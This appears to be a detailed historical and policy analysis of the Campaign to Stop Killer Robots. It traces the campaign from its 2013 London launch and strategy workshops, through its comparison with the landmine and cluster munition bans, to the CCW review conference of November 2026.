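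Drones were a more delicate issue because the groups in the room included Drone Wars UK, Reprieve and CODEPINK, whose co-founder Medea Benjamin campaigned against American drone strikes. Wareham reported that the campaign would not extend its demand to armed drones, but would try to find wording that everyone could accept. This kept the target narrow but risked suggesting that a weapon is acceptable as long as a person fires it. Wareham later told Collective 20 that she expected work on the two issues to come together eventually.

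The campaigners also put off defining what they wanted to ban. Docherty's legal workshop thought a definition premature because negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. The technical workshop had already found one difficult to write. Richard Moyes reported that everyone agreed people must control attacks, but that a person who simply presses a button when a red light comes on adds very little. Yet a ship's gun that fires at missiles almost by itself seemed acceptable. The group also worried that any definition would appear to approve whatever it left out.

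They also didn't have a good answer on when such weapons would arrive. Goose had told Democracy Now! that most roboticists expected them in 10 to 30 years, although cruder versions might come much sooner. When Russell later asked his robotics colleagues, they said "18 months, tops".

### Rehearsing the objections

Goose and Thomas Nash ran a workshop on the case against a ban. Nash admitted afterwards that the participants did not always have a "slam-dunk" answer.

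They had most trouble with the claim that robots might protect civilians better than soldiers do. Tom Standage of The Economist had made this argument on Democracy Now!, pointing out that a programmer could forbid a robot soldier to rape or to burn villages. Three workshops came up with different replies:

- Nash's group answered that letting machines decide whom to kill crosses a moral boundary, whatever the results.
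- Docherty's group appealed to precaution. Governments should not wait to find out whether the weapons work and then see if they change their minds.
- Peter Asaro's ethics group said that dangerous robots were much more likely to spread than safe ones. But Asaro thought it stronger to argue from rights, because it is wrong to let a machine take away someone's right to life without human judgement.

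None of these shows that robots would be worse at protecting civilians, and Docherty's answer would lose its force once the tests looked good.

When critics said that robots keep soldiers safe, the campaigners asked whether soldiers or civilians should bear the risks of war. They also argued that if rivals were going to build the weapons anyway, a country like Britain, which said it had no plans to do so, would gain from an early rule that bound the others. Critics also held that existing law was enough. Nash's group answered that states had banned other weapons when general law failed to control them, and Docherty's group added that a special treaty brings more stigma and covers development and production as well as use.

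Verification was a weakness in the case for a ban, because a government could add the software for full autonomy at the last minute and an inspector might not be able to tell. The campaigners said that other treaties offered models for checking compliance, but they also listed "how to verify a ban" among the subjects still to research.

### Goose's case for a preemptive ban

Goose gave the longest opening speech. He covered the legal and technical arguments but expected the moral one to "carry the day". He said that people react with disbelief when they realise no human would be involved in the decision to kill, and that campaigners could build on this "ugh" factor.

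This emphasis differs from that of *Losing Humanity*, which his division had published five months earlier. He gave no reason for the change, but the moral objection, unlike the legal one, would still apply if robots improved.

Goose thought the campaign probably couldn't stop advanced militaries from pursuing greater autonomy, which they saw as the future of warfare. But it could try to make governments draw a red line before weapons reached the point where no person was "meaningfully involved in or in control of" decisions to target and fire. Such a ban would allow a great deal of military robotics to continue, which presumably made it easier to propose. Its scope would depend on how "meaningfully" was defined.

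Goose cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which he had helped to bring about, as a precedent. People had felt the same revulsion then, he said, and states had agreed on a ban without waiting for victims. But he also told the conference that this time campaigners would be trying to stop "a new method of warfare" as well as a weapon.

He thought it both a drawback and a big advantage that the weapons did not really exist. Hardly any government had an explicit policy of acquiring them, and even the American directive showed hesitation. He had also found a lot of resistance to the weapons inside the armed forces, from people who regarded life-and-death decisions as their own job. He thought this would change as money went into the technology and generals built their plans around it. He also feared that states in an arms race would add crude software to weapons they already had rather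 than wait for good AI.

Goose drew on the landmine and cluster munition campaigns for his strategy. He said the new campaign would need a wide coalition of NGOs, a core group of "champion governments", and the involvement of the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN agencies. He did not say where states should negotiate. Participants in Nash's workshop on international outreach decided to leave that question open until the campaign had studied what different governments wanted. In the meantime, they suggested smaller steps, such as national moratoriums, a ban through the parliament of a country like Belgium, and "killer robot-free zones".

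### Launch day, 23 April

The press conference began at 10.30 the next morning at the Frontline Club in London. Nash chaired it, and Williams, Sharkey and Goose spoke. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) calls on states to achieve a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty as well as national laws and other measures. The campaign included development because it wanted to stop the weapons before anyone had them.

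In the launch statement, Sharkey said killer robots are weapons run by computers, not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots", and that an enemy could hack, jam or fool them.

At lunchtime the campaigners went to Parliament Square with a talking robot called David Wreckham, which handed out bumper stickers to tourists. British NGOs then delivered a letter asking the prime minister, David Cameron, to clarify the country's policy and support a treaty. They had little reason to expect him to agree quickly, because a Foreign Office minister had told parliament in March that existing law was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban.

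A briefing in parliament that afternoon went better. According to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of AI choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted to make it illegal worldwide. The Ministry of Defence was less forthcoming. It told journalists it had "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*.

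### Who did what

The steering committee made the decisions. The launch statement gives only Wareham a title in the campaign itself, that of "initial coordinator". She planned the conference with Kate Castenson of Human Rights Watch and Laura Boillot of Article 36, and wrote the report on it afterwards. She also handled communications, and aimed to have something new to announce at least every month so that the campaign would not "launch and then go away".

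Goose worked more on strategy than on daily tasks. He set out the argument and the plan, and helped run the workshops on opposition and research. As head of the Arms Division, he also ran the office where Wareham and Castenson worked, which gave him considerable influence without a formal post in the campaign. He was still chairing the landmine and cluster munition coalitions, which had by then joined as the ICBL-CMC. At the end of the conference he told participants, "You never meet just to meet," meaning that they should leave with an aggressive plan.

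Williams was the public voice. She had also helped start the conversation. She told the conference that she became determined to talk to other NGOs about a ban because of what she learned while writing about drones. By April she was drafting a joint letter from Nobel peace laureates. Sharkey explained the technology to journalists and was organising a statement by scientists. Asaro worked on the ethics, and Jürgen Altmann was available to speak about German policy.

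Article 36 hosted the launch and did much of the policy work. Boillot chaired the opening session and dealt with the British press. Nash led international outreach and work on British policy, while Moyes led the discussion of what human control means and what research the campaign needed. Docherty covered the law and helped Nash with outreach. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada ran the workshop on national campaigning with Boillot. Miriam Struyk of PAX worked with Wareham on messaging and with Asaro on ethics.

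Six of the eleven people who ran workshops came from Human Rights Watch or Article 36. Pugwash and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, sent people but ran no sessions, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom is not on the list of participants.

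## How well the landmine model worked, from May 2013 to November 2026

One week after the London launch, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, issued a report on what he called lethal autonomous robots. He reviewed a wide range of objections to the weapons and asked every country to adopt a national moratorium while governments discussed how to respond. This was less than the campaign wanted, since governments can lift a moratorium, but it gave them an official proposal to respond to.

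States responded on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 20 states that spoke on the subject, all for the first time, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. None of the 20 disputed that the subject was urgent. Only Britain publicly opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. By the end of October, another 15 states had given their views at the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

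On 15 November the members of the CCW, then 117 states, agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following year. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired the session, had drafted the proposal. Eighteen states responded, nearly all in favour, and none objected. Pakistan was the most sympathetic to a ban and pointed out that the CCW had prohibited blinding lasers in advance. The campaign had doubled in size since April, to 48 NGOs in 23 countries.

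The new campaign had a diplomatic process less than seven months after its launch, whereas the ICBL formed in 1992 and did not begin regular meetings with pro-ban governments until 1996. In its review of the year, the new campaign claimed "much of the credit" for drawing attention to the weapons.

The claim seems fair for the attention but weaker for the diplomacy. The UN dated Heyns's report 9 April, two weeks before the launch, and his predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised lethal robotic technology with the General Assembly in 2010. The diplomats in Geneva also had their own reasons to welcome a new subject. According to the campaign's review, they did not want the CCW to become as "moribund" as the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, which had done no substantive work since 1997.

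States could also easily agree to talks because Simon-Michel had deliberately kept the mandate broad and it committed nobody to a treaty. Both supporters of a ban and states hoping to delay it could back a four-day meeting. The United States asked for as much time as possible for "serious, meaningful reflection".

### Where landmines were a poor guide

Brian Wood of Amnesty International had cautioned the London conference about analogies with landmines. The first problem was that the campaigners had no evidence of harm to show a sceptical government. The earlier campaigns had surgeons' records of mine injuries and field studies of unexploded submunitions in Lebanon, but as far as anyone knew in 2013, no fully autonomous weapon had hurt anyone.

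They replied that a preemptive ban is meant to act before there are victims, as states had done with blinding lasers. But that argument works only until the weapons have victims. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone that way.

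Accounts from November 2026 still differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs that think tank on the risks of advanced technology, says autonomous weapons "are killing innocent civilians". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, attributes to activists the claim that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, and adds that they have not been widely rolled out.

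It may stay hard to establish whether a person or a program picked a drone's target. Surgeons can recognise mine injuries and clearance teams can count unexploded bomblets, but a drone's wreckage will not usually settle the question. The best evidence would be in the software and the operator's logs, which are held by the army that launched the drone. So the campaign has been losing its claim to be acting early without gaining the kind of proof that helped ban cluster munitions.

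It was also harder to define what to ban. Mines are objects that a government can count and destroy in front of inspectors, but autonomy is something a weapon does, and a software update might add it to a drone that a person had steered the day before. The London workshops had put off writing a definition. In November 2013, several governments were also untroubled by not having one, and said the lack of clarity was exactly why experts should start work.

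Postponing the definition did the mine campaign no harm because everybody roughly knew what a mine was, but it let governments spend years discussing what lethal autonomous weapons were. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

The third difficulty was who makes the weapons. Most armies could do without antipersonnel mines, and a treaty without the United States, Russia and China still covered most of the countries where people were stepping on them. Steve Goose had warned at the launch that advanced militaries saw autonomy as the future of warfare. A treaty without those militaries would have much less to prohibit.

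Campaigners usually answer that a treaty stigmatises a weapon even for states that refuse to sign it. American policy offers some evidence for this. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but in 2014 it gave up using antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The effect can wear off, though. The United States reversed that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and then approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

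A better answer might be that the great powers are no longer the only makers of these weapons. Turkey built the Kargu-2, and many countries could make small drones with some ability to find targets. A treaty among willing states could therefore bind some producers, which was much less obvious in 2013.

### Arguments that a better robot would defeat

The early publicity relied heavily on the claim that robots could not tell civilians from soldiers, although Article 36 and Peter Asaro had both preferred other arguments in 2013. If engineers built a robot that made fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier, the same reasoning would favor using it.

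Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, developed this into a criticism of the whole strategy. Sauer was an ally of the campaign, as a member of ICRAC. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) they argued that campaigners should put human dignity first. They held that letting a machine decide to kill a person is wrong, however accurate the machine becomes, because it treats the person as a data point.

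Their longer study, *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), compares the campaign's strategy with those behind the bans on blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign was unlikely to get a binding treaty because it had copied earlier successes instead of fitting its strategy to autonomous weapons. It had treated these weapons as a category of hardware, like mines, but autonomy is a function that almost any system can have. They recommended that the campaign focus less on banning an object and on harm to civilians, and more on a duty to keep people in control of the use of force.

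All three of the earlier efforts ended in a treaty, so the comparison can show how the new campaign differs from successful ones, but not which differences would make a campaign fail. Including failed efforts, such as the attempts to ban depleted uranium weapons, would help identify those differences.

The campaigners had partly answered the criticism before the longer study appeared. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) based its case on the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. This gave diplomats a legal basis for the moral objection. The campaigners also had a practical reason to keep talking about civilians, because the CCW exists to apply the laws of war and its delegates expect arguments based on those laws.

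The dignity argument isn't decisive either. Someone killed by a missile that an officer aimed from another continent has not obviously been shown more respect than someone killed by a program. A government that doubts the dignity argument will keep asking which method kills fewer civilians, and the campaign needs an answer to that too.

### Staying in the consensus room

The founders left open the choice of forum, which turned out to be one of the main questions. At the end of 2013 the campaign wrote that whether a ban came through a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty "really is not the question".

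There was a decent case for the CCW at first, since nearly all the states developing the weapons belonged to it, it had produced the blinding lasers protocol, and no other body was offering to hold talks. The campaigners knew that a single state could block a decision, and had complained about this rule in the communiqué of October 2012. When the chair gavelled the 2013 mandate through, they felt what the review called "a collective sigh of relief" that no state had blocked it.

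The mine campaigners gave up on the CCW in 1996, after one review conference had failed them. The cluster munition campaigners did the same in 2006. The killer robots campaign first faced this choice in December 2021, when states at a review conference could not agree to negotiate. In November 2022 Human Rights Watch published *An Agenda for Action*, which urged governments to start a separate process like the ones for mines and cluster munitions. It also suggested the General Assembly, which decides by vote and had produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

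Governments made only partial use of the General Assembly. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to informal consultations in New York, but these were not negotiations. The drafting stayed in Geneva. According to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), the CCW told its expert group in 2023 to write "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

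By the summer of 2026 the campaign, now usually called just Stop Killer Robots, was focusing on that text. A briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. The expert group finished its work a few weeks later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Human Rights Watch had recommended a way round the CCW four years earlier, but it was again asking the CCW for a mandate and wanted the November review conference to begin negotiations.

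There were reasons beyond inertia to stay in the CCW. In *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group's mandate ran out that year. Campaigners would also have a much better case for leaving if the CCW refused after that preparation.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also been in Norway's core group on cluster munitions, so the campaign had something like the "champion governments" that Goose had asked for in 2013.

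Russia blocked the agenda on the first day (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings. Support for a treaty was still broad. Midway through the week the campaign published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). A Reuters report, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026), puts the figure at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

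The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Delegates had spent hours of the last night on a few words. Russia would not accept "negotiate", so the 128 member states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the two years to 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold points out that turning the result into a binding protocol would need a further decision at a later CCW meeting, and any member could hold that up too.

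People who attended that week described the deal very differently. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat in the chair, called it a significant achievement. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Beatrice Fihn, who used to run the campaign that won the nuclear ban treaty, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

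This was some progress from the 2023 mandate, under which the expert group had been working on elements of an instrument. Its successor is supposed to produce the instrument. But the CCW took three years to make that change, and every later step still requires consensus.

Set against the earlier campaigns, the numbers are striking:

| Weapon | States behind the push when the CCW fell short | What happened next |
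|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines, 1996 | More than 40 for a total ban | Canada invited pro-ban states to Ottawa within six months |
| Cluster munitions, 2006 | 26 for a mandate to negotiate | Norway announced separate talks the same day |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 98 for a binding instrument | Two more years of CCW talks |

The figures aren't quite comparable, since wanting some kind of binding instrument is a weaker position than wanting a total ban. Even so, a lack of supportive governments can hardly explain why this campaign has no treaty. Ninety-eight is also more than two-thirds of the CCW's membership, and two-thirds was the share needed to change the draft cluster munition treaty in Dublin, although some of the 98 may not be CCW members.

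In the days after the conference, the news agencies reported no government offering to host separate talks, as Canada had done for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. But Tegmark urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", and Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials also wanted states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

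Leaving the CCW would be riskier than it was in 1996 or 2006, because the states most likely to stay are the ones with the most advanced weapons. The main argument for remaining is that the CCW can bind those states, but in thirteen years it has not bound them to anything. That argument will be hard to make again if the 2028 deadline passes without a binding agreement.

### A different demand and different leaders

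By the time the campaign went to Geneva in 2026, its demands had changed somewhat from those it made in London. In its launch statement, it demanded a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In November 2019 it published a set of treaty elements built around a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. By 2021 it had settled on calling for a treaty that would prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target human beings, and would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

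In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had declined to call for a ban when the campaign began, recommended much the same combination. Many governments now use it too. Thoeni told AFP that the coming talks should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which are lawful but open to regulation (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

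The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2012 proposal also allowed some machines, such as the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It called them "automatic" and kept them outside the definition. The newer version starts from a wide definition that includes those guns, then sorts weapons by how people use them and against whom. This resolves much of the trouble over definitions and is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. But it is harder to reduce to a slogan, and it means accepting in writing that some autonomous weapons are legitimate.

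The new demand probably helped win support from governments. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in August 2020, and six years later 98 supported a binding instrument. However, a binding instrument is easier to support than a ban, and some of the 98 had wanted binding rules all along. The new demand did not persuade Russia or the United States. This is some evidence against the idea that the campaign's main problem was an unsuitable message, because by 2026 the campaign had changed its message and the same consensus rule was still an obstacle.

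The leaders changed too. Mary Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021, after Human Rights Watch had provided the campaign's coordinator for more than eight years. The campaign now has its own staff and an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, who spoke for it in Geneva. Goose stepped down as director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division in April 2024. Verity Coyle, the organization's deputy director for arms, told reporters that the outcome of the 2026 conference was "disappointing" and that the technology was "racing ahead".
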